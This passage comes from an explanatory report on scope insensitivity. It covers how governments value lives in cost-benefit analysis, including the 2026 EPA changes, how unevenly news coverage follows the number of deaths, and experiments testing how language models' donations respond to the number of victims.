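There is little evidence about how long these effects last. Small and colleagues collected donations minutes after the lesson, so their results cannot show whether people would remember it when the next appeal arrived. Comparison and unit asking do not depend on memory, because the fundraiser can build them into every appeal. But donors who recognize unit asking may learn to name a smaller sum for the first person. Comparison is less vulnerable, because donors who know its purpose can still see how many people are on each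 side. Governments that use cost-benefit analysis build a similar comparison into their procedures.

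## How do governments count lives in cost-benefit analysis?

Governments that use cost-benefit analysis multiply the number of deaths they expect a rule to prevent by a fixed sum of money. A rule that saves 1,000 people therefore counts for 1,000 times as much as a rule that saves one, however officials feel about the numbers. This corrects scope insensitivity in the analysis, but only for deaths that the agency counts and prices. Agencies also often make decisions that go against their own analysis.

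### From a small risk to a price per death

Governments count each life saved at a fixed sum called the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, to prevent that death, and this total is the value of a statistical life.

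The EPA adds that the value of a statistical life is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Thomas Schelling contrasted a six-year-old girl who needs an operation with the unidentified patients of underfunded Massachusetts hospitals, and the EPA's figure applies only to cases like the patients'.

To calculate the benefit of a rule, analysts use

B = N × V

where N is the number of deaths they expect the rule to prevent and V is the value of a statistical life. Suppose a narrow safety rule would prevent 20 deaths a year at a cost of $100 million, and a broader one would prevent 200 at a cost of $1.5 billion. With V at $10 million, the benefits are $200 million and $2 billion. After subtracting the costs, the broader rule comes out ahead by $500 million to $100 million.

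An official who valued lives on a logarithmic scale would choose differently, because saving 200 people would seem only about 1.8 times as good as saving 20. If the narrow rule were worth $200 million to this official, the broader one would be worth about $350 million, far less than it costs.

Each person whose preferences go into V considers only a small risk to themselves, and analysts account for the number of people by multiplying. The formula therefore doesn't require anyone to imagine 200 deaths.

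### How economists estimate the figure

Most US estimates come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that require similar skills, and economists estimate the difference with an equation such as

annual pay = a + b × (annual risk of death) + other features of the job and worker

Here b is the value of a statistical life. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death and pays $1,000 more, b is $10 million. The method assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. The estimate can also be wrong if dangerous jobs are unpleasant in ways the equation leaves out.

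Economists also study what people pay for safer cars or bicycle helmets, and they run contingent valuation surveys about small risks. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, cites an OECD review of 277 such valuation studies from 49 countries.

Agencies choose different figures from this research. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reports roughly $11.7 million for the EPA.

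| Government | Value per death prevented | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 base year, in effect since March 2026 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | About $11.7 million | Press report, January 2026 |
| Australia | A$5.7 million | 2024 dollars |
| United Kingdom | About £2 million | Early 2020s |

The US transportation figure was $9.1 million for 2012, so it has risen by 56% in 13 years. The department raises it for inflation and for growth in real incomes, because richer people will pay more for safety.

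Agencies normally assign the same value to every life. But in 2024 guidance, the Consumer Product Safety Commission valued the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026). Its reasons included weak supporting evidence, the risk of lawsuits, and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify the regulations it wanted.

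### Surveys about risk have a scope problem too

Surveys can supply a single value of a statistical life only if the amount people offer rises roughly in proportion to the reduction in risk. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death should pay almost $200 to remove a 2 in 100,000 risk, because spending the first $100 makes little difference to what they can afford.

In *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999), James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed earlier surveys of health risks and ran new ones. They found that the amount people said they would pay usually rose much too little for larger risk reductions, and sometimes did not rise at all. Economists use such answers to help governments take the number of deaths into account, so this scope insensitivity is present in the data they rely on.

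Because of scope insensitivity, the estimated value of preventing a death depends on which risk the researcher asks about. If people would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 but only $150 to remove one ten times as large, the first answer implies $10 million per death prevented and the second implies $1.5 million. In Carson and Mitchell's drinking-water survey, the two values implied by people's answers differed by a factor of 150.

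Agencies and researchers have dealt with this in several ways. The US Department of Transportation based its 2013 figure on wage studies. The Department of Health and Human Services uses surveys as well as wage studies, but its *Standard RIA Values 2026* (2026) explains that its estimates come from a literature review with set criteria for including studies. The reviewers, Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt, looked for evidence that survey answers varied with the size of the risk reduction.

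Better explanations of risk can also help. In a 2001 experiment, Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham showed some respondents a large array of dots to illustrate the risk of dying in a car accident. The amount these respondents were willing to pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk reduction, which was not true of respondents who saw no visual aid.

In Britain, Carthy and colleagues (1999) found that the amount people would pay for road safety barely changed with the number of deaths prevented. So instead of asking people to price a tiny risk directly, they asked what people would pay to avoid a nonfatal injury, and then what risk of death they would accept in a treatment for it. Someone who would pay £1,000 to avoid an injury, and would accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to avoid it, implicitly values preventing a death at £1 million. People may still misjudge the treatment's risk, but it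 is much larger than the risks in most safety surveys.

Agencies also check whether their conclusions would change if they valued each prevented death differently. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set a central value of $9.1 million, along with values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million for analysts to use when repeating their calculations. A rule that cost $8 million per death prevented would pass at the central value but fail at the low one.

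If V is wrong, a government may spend too much or too little on safety in general. But the error cannot reintroduce scope insensitivity, because the agency applies the same V to every death. Even if the true value is half the official one, preventing 1,000 deaths still counts for 1,000 times as much as preventing one.

### Does the analysis change decisions?

If governments followed this method consistently, they would not pay vastly more to save lives in one program than in another. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, found such differences in American spending. It compared the cost per life-year saved (each additional year that someone lives) for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year.

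"Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness" (1995) put the median cost of saving one year of life in the United States at $42,000. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. A year later, Tengs and Graham estimated that the country could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year at no additional cost by moving money among 185 of the measures.

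The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that most of the environmental measures in that estimate had never taken effect, so the government could not have saved money by dropping them. Their objection weakens the claim that regulation wasted enough money to save 60,000 people, but it does not account for the large differences in cost among the measures that did take effect.

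The research also doesn't show what would have happened without cost-benefit analysis. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock, 2008) reviewed the evidence and found little sign of a substantial overall effect, although analysis seemed to have improved some individual rules.

Cost-benefit analysis probably contributed to the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the permitted amount of lead in gasoline by about 90%. The agency's economists had estimated that the benefits would be several times the costs. A few years earlier, according to the economist W. Kip Viscusi, the White House blocked a rule that would require warning labels on dangerous workplace chemicals. The Labor Department had valued each death at the worker's lost earnings, and the costs exceeded the benefits. Viscusi instead used the value of a statistical life, which was about ten times as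 high, and the White House approved the rule.

Under recent presidents of both parties, the EPA has issued rules whose estimated costs exceeded their estimated benefits. In 2024, under Joe Biden, the agency tightened limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the agency expected $430 million in health and climate benefits and $860 million in costs, though it put no price on some benefits, such as lower exposure to mercury. In February 2026, under Donald Trump, the agency repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and advertised savings of $1.3 trillion. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the agency's own analysis found that the repeal's costs would exceed its savings.

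Agencies can ignore the result of a cost-benefit analysis partly because the law often requires them to decide on other grounds. For example, the Clean Air Act does not allow the EPA to consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. A cost-benefit analysis can count saving 200 people as ten times as good as saving 20, but officials are not obliged to follow it.

### Is it wrong to put a price on life?

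Ackerman and Heinzerling object in *Priceless* (2004) to valuing lives by the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, because a child who breathes polluted air has made no such bargain. They also argue that officials who see a precise dollar total tend to overlook what economists could not price, so the calculation often favors weaker rules.

Viscusi replies that any limited budget puts an implicit price on preventing a death, because a government that declines to spend $5 million on a safety measure has judged that preventing those deaths is worth less than that. He also argues that an explicit figure usually protects people better than the alternatives, as with the warning labels. These are good answers to the claim that pricing always devalues life, but they don't address the objection about consent, because the risks workers accept for a higher wage may not show what risks people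 would accept from a factory next door.

Sunstein, who headed the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, defends cost-benefit analysis as a way to correct errors of judgment. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), he argued that people demand action against vivid dangers and neglect larger ones that do not come to mind. Calculating costs and benefits forces officials to consider the size of both kinds of danger. This is the strongest reason to think the method corrects for scope insensitivity, but it works only if someone has estimated the size of the less vivid danger.

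Critics also worry about distribution. Poor people can afford to pay less for safety, so a separate figure for each income group would make their deaths count for less. Most governments avoid this within their own borders by using a single figure. Sunstein points out that a uniform figure can still harm the people it is meant to protect. A household that would pay at most $40 to remove a small risk is worse off if a rule removes the risk but adds $100 to the household's bills, though it gains if somebody else pays.

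When economists compare countries, they again value lives unequally. In 1995, economists contributing to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a death in a rich country at about 15 times as much as one in a poor country, and several governments protested. Within each country, the total value still rose in proportion to the number of deaths, but 10 deaths in a rich country counted for more than 100 in a poor one.

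Later deaths can also count for less because analysts discount future benefits, treating a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar today. The table shows how many immediate deaths have the same weight as 1,000 deaths in 40 years, if the value of a statistical life stays constant.

| Annual discount rate | Equivalent number of immediate deaths |
|---|---|
| 2% | 453 |
| 3% | 307 |
| 7% | 67 |

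Economists reply that they are discounting the money people would pay, not the worth of future people. They add that the value placed on a life should grow as incomes rise, which would partly offset the discounting. At a 7% discount rate, however, that value would have to grow very fast to keep deaths in the distant future from counting for almost nothing.

### Where multiplication breaks down

The value of a statistical life is estimated from how people trade money against small risks of death, and people cannot pay to remove large risks at the same rate. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk would, at that rate, have to pay $1 million to remove a 1 in 10 risk, which is more than most people have.

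A whole country can also spend only so much to prevent deaths. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. At $14.2 million per death, about 2.1 million deaths would cost a full year's output, and the deaths of all 340 million Americans would cost about 160 times that output. No government could spend that much, and a disaster on that scale would destroy the economy needed to fund its prevention.

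Analysts can avoid totals too large for any government to pay by valuing a small chance of a catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself. If a program removed a 1-in-a-million annual chance of an event that would kill every American, it would prevent an average of 340 deaths a year. Its benefit would be about $4.8 billion a year, which the government could afford.

But a program that prevented 340 separate road deaths each year would have the same value. The formula counts only expected deaths, so it leaves out what would be lost if everyone died together, including institutions, children not yet born and anyone who could rebuild. The people whose wages and survey answers produced V also assumed that their families and the economy would outlast them. Proportional counting may therefore give too low a value for preventing catastrophes, although it still gives far more weight to a million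 deaths than a logarithmic scale would.

### What US agencies were doing in 2026

Presidents of both parties have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. The current requirement is Executive Order 12866, and the main instructions for applying it are in Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003.

The Biden administration revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* lists the main changes as a discount rate of 2%, guidance on analyzing who gains and who loses, and an explanation of when agencies may count effects outside the United States. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the budget office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, under which agencies are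 to focus on Americans and use discount rates of 3% and 7%.

The requirement still applied in late 2026. That November, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) highlighted an article by two tax-policy experts who wanted an exemption from it.

The EPA nevertheless stopped pricing deaths from two of the most harmful air pollutants, fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone. It announced the change in January 2026 in a rule on gas turbines. In its analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) argued that past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It said it would keep quantifying emissions but would not put a dollar value on the health benefits until it had enough confidence in the modeling.

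Some of the agency's concerns are reasonable. When detailed modeling was impractical, it had assigned the same average benefit to each ton of pollution prevented, although a ton released near a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. The effects of pollution are also harder to measure where the air is already fairly clean.

But uncertainty is a reason to give a range, as Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, says in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. Resources for the Future notes that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. The institute's economists have spent years developing these methods and have an interest in defending them. Still, the turbine analysis supports their complaint that the EPA applied a stricter standard to benefits than to costs, because it gives dollar figures for the costs to industry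 even though it describes those as uncertain too.

EPA administrator Lee Zeldin wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). An agency spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact" (*EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings*, 2026).

The turbine analysis makes this hard to accept. It describes asthma, lung damage and premature death but does not estimate how many people the rule would save or harm, so it lacks both N and V. The EPA projected net savings for industry of $34 million to $87 million through 2032, at a discount rate of 3%. At $11.7 million per death, three to eight additional deaths would cancel those savings. Readers cannot tell whether the rule would cause that many, fewer or none.

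Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told KIOS in *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when they have no dollar value beside the costs. Hsee's experiments on judging unfamiliar numbers suggest the same. An official who reads that a rule saves $87 million and reduces "premature mortality" can compare the $87 million with other budgets but has no way to judge the reduction in mortality.

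Assigning a dollar value to lives can greatly change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent in 2032. If the analysis had assigned no value to preventing deaths and illnesses, it would have shown costs and almost no benefits.

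Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026) lists later rules on vehicles, coal plants and wood products in which the EPA gave no value to health benefits, and says the agency has extended the approach to other pollutants. The article is an opinion piece that calls the practice illegal. Four environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund (2026), have petitioned the EPA to reconsider the turbine rule. The Department of Transportation still values each death prevented at $14.2 million, so the federal government assigns a dollar value to preventing deaths from car crashes but not from the soot in car exhaust.

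Outside researchers can still do the calculation. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* modeled the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and power plants together with a proposed rollback of other vehicle standards. It estimated that the additional fine particles and ozone would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. The health benefits lost from the power plant repeal alone were worth more than twice the savings the EPA had claimed.

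## Does news coverage follow the number of deaths?

News coverage follows the number of deaths only loosely. A government agency can value every death equally, but editors have no rule requiring them to do so. When disasters are otherwise similar, the deadlier ones are more likely to make the news. But across causes of death, coverage depends much more on how people die than on how many die. Developers train language models partly on news text, so the models could learn from this uneven coverage.

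### Articles per death

In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared how often newspapers reported different causes of death with how often people died of them. According to *Charting Death*, a later student project on the same question, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides did, but newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides. Homicides therefore got nearly 3,000 times as many articles per death, and those articles tended to be more than twice as long.

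Owen Shen, a student, found that coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* was also out of proportion to deaths. Nieman Lab (2019) reports that heart disease received about a tenth of the coverage its share of deaths would suggest, while homicide received 31 times its share.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) repeated the comparison for the United States in 2023. It covered 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of all deaths, and counted articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets covered causes of death similarly, despite their different politics.

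In the published figures for *The New York Times*, heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and received 2.8% of the coverage, or about 0.0966 times its share of deaths (2.8/29). Homicide received 43 times its share. The newspaper therefore published roughly 445 times as many articles per homicide death as per death from heart disease (43/0.0966).

The exact figure depends on how researchers count. In the methods note *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) explains that an article had to mention a cause several times to be counted, which excluded most obituaries. The search terms for homicide included "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime", so articles about attacks that killed nobody could count. But the overall pattern was similar in a collection of more than 200 American news sources.

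The ratio for terrorism is much less reliable. Our World in Data puts terrorism's share of coverage at more than 18,000 times its share of deaths, but it counted articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts and only the 16 deaths in the United States. If 32 people had died there and coverage had stayed the same, the ratio would have halved.

Coverage doesn't follow changes in death rates either. Calvin Isch of CSSLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, studied coverage of 14 risks in 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020. He found that the media amplified sensational risks and gave too little attention to chronic ones. Our World in Data, citing this study, notes that changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage.

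### When is unequal coverage reasonable?

A newspaper that covered causes of death in proportion to the number of people they kill would not necessarily inform its readers better. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and Our World in Data points out that the headline would be the same each morning. More deaths also don't create proportionally more to report. One good article about blood pressure can help a million readers, but a thousand more articles would add little.

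Some deaths also raise public questions. After a killing, people need to know whether the police caught the right person and whether the trial was fair. Blame also matters when a company sells a dangerous product or an official ignores a warning. A report can be especially useful if readers can still avoid the danger, as with contaminated food. But preventability is also a reason to cover heart disease more, because treatment and changes in habits prevent many deaths from it.

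A single year's deaths can also understate a threat. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023 but almost 3,000 on one day in 2001, so a newspaper that ignored terrorism in quiet years would serve its readers badly. These reasons explain why coverage shouldn't be strictly proportional to deaths, but they don't establish that 445 is the right ratio.

Unequal coverage misleads readers who treat it as a guide to how common each danger is. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over the period. In another survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of people who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. The news may not have caused this difference, because people who live in dangerous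 places have more reason to follow local crime news.

### How many deaths does a disaster need?

Coverage can also affect who receives help. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They checked whether the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN mentioned each disaster, and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief. The networks covered about one disaster in 10, and the office responded to about one in five.

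Eisensee and Strömberg found that deadlier disasters were more likely to make the news. A tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. They assumed a logarithmic relationship in their models, so the result is not evidence that coverage follows the logarithmic curve in Fechner's law rather than some other curve.

The type of disaster mattered far more. The table shows how often the networks covered each type. It also shows how many people a disaster of each type would have to kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, if the country, date and number of people affected were the same.

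| Disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The last figure is famous but the least certain. Other things being equal, a food shortage was 64 percentage points less likely to be covered than an eruption. If each tenfold increase in deaths adds 14 points, closing the gap takes about 4.6 such increases, or roughly 40,000 times as many deaths. A small error in the gap therefore produces a very large error in the number of deaths. The data included only 38 food shortages, and the standard error of their estimate was 10 points. The true ratio of food shortage deaths to earthquake deaths could plausibly be anywhere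 from several hundred to several hundred thousand.

Coverage also depended on location. A disaster in Africa needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage, and one in the Pacific needed 91 times as many.

Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that foreign coverage of a disaster was strongly related to its death toll, but that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

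Eisensee and Strömberg used competing news to test whether coverage itself affects relief, because other news can change the coverage of a disaster without changing its severity. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US relief. About a year earlier, a storm had killed 250 people in India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and the US ambassador declared a disaster two days later.

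Across the data, disasters during the Olympic Games were about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths as one at another time to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the busiest periods for news needed about six times as many deaths as one during the quietest.

The events that distracted the networks could also have distracted officials, which would reduce relief even if coverage had no influence. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore dropped the disasters that occurred during the busiest third of each year's news, and the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. Most disasters are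 not borderline cases like these, and the average effect was probably no more than 16 percentage points.

They also looked for "disaster fatigue", but found that the networks were more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. This is evidence against the idea that journalists become numb to repeated disasters within a few days.

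### Do reports of larger death tolls carry less emotion?

*The More Who Die, the Less We Care* (Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, 2020) measured the emotion in writing about deaths, which is separate from the amount of coverage. It used three collections of text: *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, online news from 2010 to 2016, and Reddit comments on politics and world news. A program found about 118,000 texts containing a number followed by one of 130 phrases such as "people died".

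The researchers then scored the other words in each text, using ratings that Americans had given to nearly 14,000 words. On a scale from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), "happiness" scores 8.48 and "rapist" scores 1.30. In both news collections, articles that mentioned 10 to 99 deaths were the most negative, and those that mentioned 1,000 or more were less negative than those that mentioned one to nine. Words that suggest excitement or intensity also became less common as the number of deaths rose.

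However, the difference in how negative the texts were is tiny. After accounting for the context of the deaths, a rise from one death to a million made a *New York Times* article less negative by about 0.04 points on the nine-point scale, and an online news article by about 0.06. Mentioning terrorism made the score about 0.08 points more negative. On Reddit, where editors do not control the wording, the number of deaths had no significant effect on how negative comments were, though words associated with fear and anger became rarer as the number rose.

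The subject of the article may explain part of the effect. A report of one murder describes the crime, while an article about thousands of deaths may also discuss relief work, budgets or diplomacy, which involve less negative words whatever the writer feels. Bhatia and colleagues accounted for 16 contexts, such as war and floods, and got similar results when they scored only the words near the mention of death. But neither step removes differences in topic within a context. The method shows a slight change in vocabulary and cannot measure the feelings of writers or readers, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

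The Twitter studies have a different problem, because they compare changes over time. Dyer and Kolic found that the use of emotional words declined after a peak in mid-to-late March 2020, when governments introduced restrictions. Any trend that ran in one direction during those months would correlate with the spread of the pandemic. Other events also affected Dyer and Kolic's word counts. Several categories rose again in the United States in late May, when a police officer murdered George Floyd and protests followed.

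Vargas, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping*, followed English-language tweets for longer, from March 2020 to June 2021. Negative words became rarer even as US deaths rose sharply in late 2020, which the researchers linked to psychophysical numbing. But people had had months to adapt by then, and the researchers credited vaccination with much of the later decline. They chose the negative words by hand, and their list includes "mind", "feel" and "mood", which are not negative in themselves.

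### What could a language model learn from this?

A language model trained on such text could learn to misestimate how often people die of each cause, associate some deaths more strongly with alarm, or give neglected deaths less weight. It could have any one of these faults without the others. The studies of coverage measured articles and posts, not language models, so they can only suggest what to test for.

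In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones. People also exaggerated the frequency of some causes compared with others that were equally common. The researchers listed disproportionate exposure to some causes among the possible reasons, and found that telling people to avoid the bias did not help.

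A language model need not make the same mistake, because its training text also includes medical papers and official statistics that state death rates directly. A model can learn from them that heart disease kills far more Americans than murder does, even if it has processed many more stories about murder. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to estimate annual deaths from many causes and checking whether it overestimates the ones that receive the most coverage.

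We have better reason to expect a model to learn the association with alarm. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* reports that articles describe sensational risks in more negative and threatening terms than chronic illnesses. Dyer and Kolic describe a 2019 study in which Sudeep Bhatia used word vectors to predict about 300 participants' judgments of how risky various dangers are. Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent words according to how people use them in text. The predictions succeeded, which shows that ordinary text contains information about what people fear. But word vectors do not make decisions, and a model that can predict people's fears will not necessarily act on them.

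Giving less weight to neglected deaths would be the most serious of these faults, because correct information would not fix it. The table shows how to tell the faults apart.

| What the model has learned | How it would show | After someone supplies the true numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong death rates | It overestimates homicides and underestimates deaths from heart disease | The error should disappear |
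| Alarm about some deaths | It describes a murder in more threatening language than a heart attack | The tone may remain without affecting decisions |
| Lower weight on neglected deaths | It would rather prevent 100 well-covered deaths than 150 neglected ones | The preference remains |

An earthquake and a drought make a fairer test of how much weight a model gives to different causes of death than homicide and heart disease do. Heart disease mostly kills older people, and someone may reasonably think that preventing a murder also prevents an injustice. Researchers could ask a model to divide aid between an earthquake and a drought, with the same number of people in danger, the same ages and the same cost per life saved. If the model consistently favored the earthquake, differences in numbers, age or cost could not explain why.

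A model that passed this test could still fail to mention some causes of death. Acisu found that malaria and tuberculosis, which kill many people worldwide, receive almost no coverage in major American outlets. Someone who asks a model which health problems a charity should work on may not think to ask about either disease. If the model tends to suggest the problems that appear most often in its training text, it could omit both, and the user would never get to compare the numbers of deaths.

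## Do language models respond to the number of lives?

Language models respond to the number of lives at stake, but much less than proportionally, and sometimes in the wrong direction. In a large donation experiment, they gave less on average to three million hungry children than to one. When models only choose between two outcomes, researchers have described their preferences with a curve that rises with the number of lives saved but flattens quickly. Neither result is a reliable guide to real decisions, because the donation experiment did not allow a proportional response and the shape of the curve depends partly on how researchers fit it.

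An early test on an online forum used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

### Giving away five dollars

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) put questions from the human donation experiments to 16 models from nine developers and collected 51,955 usable answers. The usual prompt told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5. Some of the ten experiments varied the victims, and others tested possible remedies, such as written reasoning.

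The basic experiment repeated the comparison between Rokia and the famine statistics, with four other named children as alternatives to Rokia. The models gave an average of $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a difference of d = 0.22. This average effect is close to the human one in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, a correlation of .10, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.20 and may be too high because of publication bias. Raiyan describes the models' effect as about twice the human one, but seems to have compared the d directly with the correlation.

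The average also hides large differences between models. The table shows six of the models. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

| Model | To a named child | To statistical victims | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
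| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Some of these effects are less impressive than they look. When a model's gifts hardly vary, a trivial difference can produce a sizable d. Claude Opus 4.6's d of −0.30, for example, represents a difference of five cents. Kimi K2.5's 1.56, the largest overall value in the basic experiment, is based on only 35 answers. GPT-5.2 favored the named child at one temperature and the statistical victims at the other, so it is hard to say that it has a preference.

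Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the $5 maximum every time, so it could not have shown a preference for either kind of victim. Gemini 3.1 Pro always gave the maximum to the named child, so it might have favored that child even more strongly without the limit.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and some of its figures are inconsistent. An appendix splits the 3,726 answers in the basic experiment by temperature. The average gift to a named child was $3.62 at one temperature and $3.52 at the other, so the overall average should fall between those amounts, not at $4.06. The appendix also gives a d of 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at 0.7, where most of the answers came from, so the overall effect may be smaller than 0.22.

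### From one child to three million

The basic experiment, like the original, varied the victims' names and stories along with their number, so it does not show how models respond to the number alone.

In another of Raiyan's experiments, the prompt described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children in Mali who faced severe hunger. Across 2,492 answers, the average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. This is compassion fade. Raiyan calls it psychophysical numbing, but that term applies to valuing the saving of a fixed number of lives, which nobody asked the models to do.

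The number of children mattered little compared with other influences. Its logarithm explained about 6% of the variation in gifts. It explained 33% for LLaMA 3 70B, but none for Granite 3.3 8B or Qwen3-235B.

The $5 limit prevents gifts from rising in proportion to the number of children. If a model gives $3.29 for one child, a proportional gift would be $32.90 for ten children and almost $10 million for three million. Even a model that valued every life equally would have to give about the same amount in every version, but the limit cannot explain why gifts fell.

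Part of the 91-cent difference may be a response to Amara's name and age. Even the version meant to contain only the number described the single child as "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the 100,000 children were anonymous. The prompt also gave the number of children in danger, not the number a donation would help. A few dollars might feed Amara for a while but would do little for three million children, so a model could give less to the larger group without valuing each child less.

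The instructions raise a further doubt. In both this experiment and the next, the prompt described the model as a participant in a behavioral economics study and instructed it to answer "as a person would". A model that followed this instruction was predicting what a human donor would do, and the same model might divide a health budget quite differently.

Raiyan also compared one sick child with a group of eight, as Kogut and Ritov had. The prompts ranged from anonymous children to full descriptions with names, ages, appearance and favorite activities. The models gave $3.60 to the single child and $3.59 to the group when the children were fully described, and $3.33 and $3.13 when they were anonymous.

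Full descriptions raised the models' gifts to the group by about 46 cents and to the single child by about 27 cents, whereas in the original human study identification raised gifts only to a single child. The models' results look much more like the large replication by Majumder and colleagues, in which Americans with the same $5 limit offered almost identical amounts for one identified child and for eight. The prompt asked the models to predict people's answers, and they may have done this well. Still, giving the same amount for eight times as many children is clearly scope insensitive, whether the gift reflects the model's own preference or its imitation of someone else's.

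The models also rated their feelings after reading about the children. Distress ratings accounted for about 27% of the effect of identification on donations, and sympathy ratings for only 6%. Kogut and Ritov also found, in people, that distress predicted donations when sympathy did not. But a model can report distress because people in such studies usually do, so the ratings are weak evidence that anything like distress caused the donations.

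### Advising a household on a water tax

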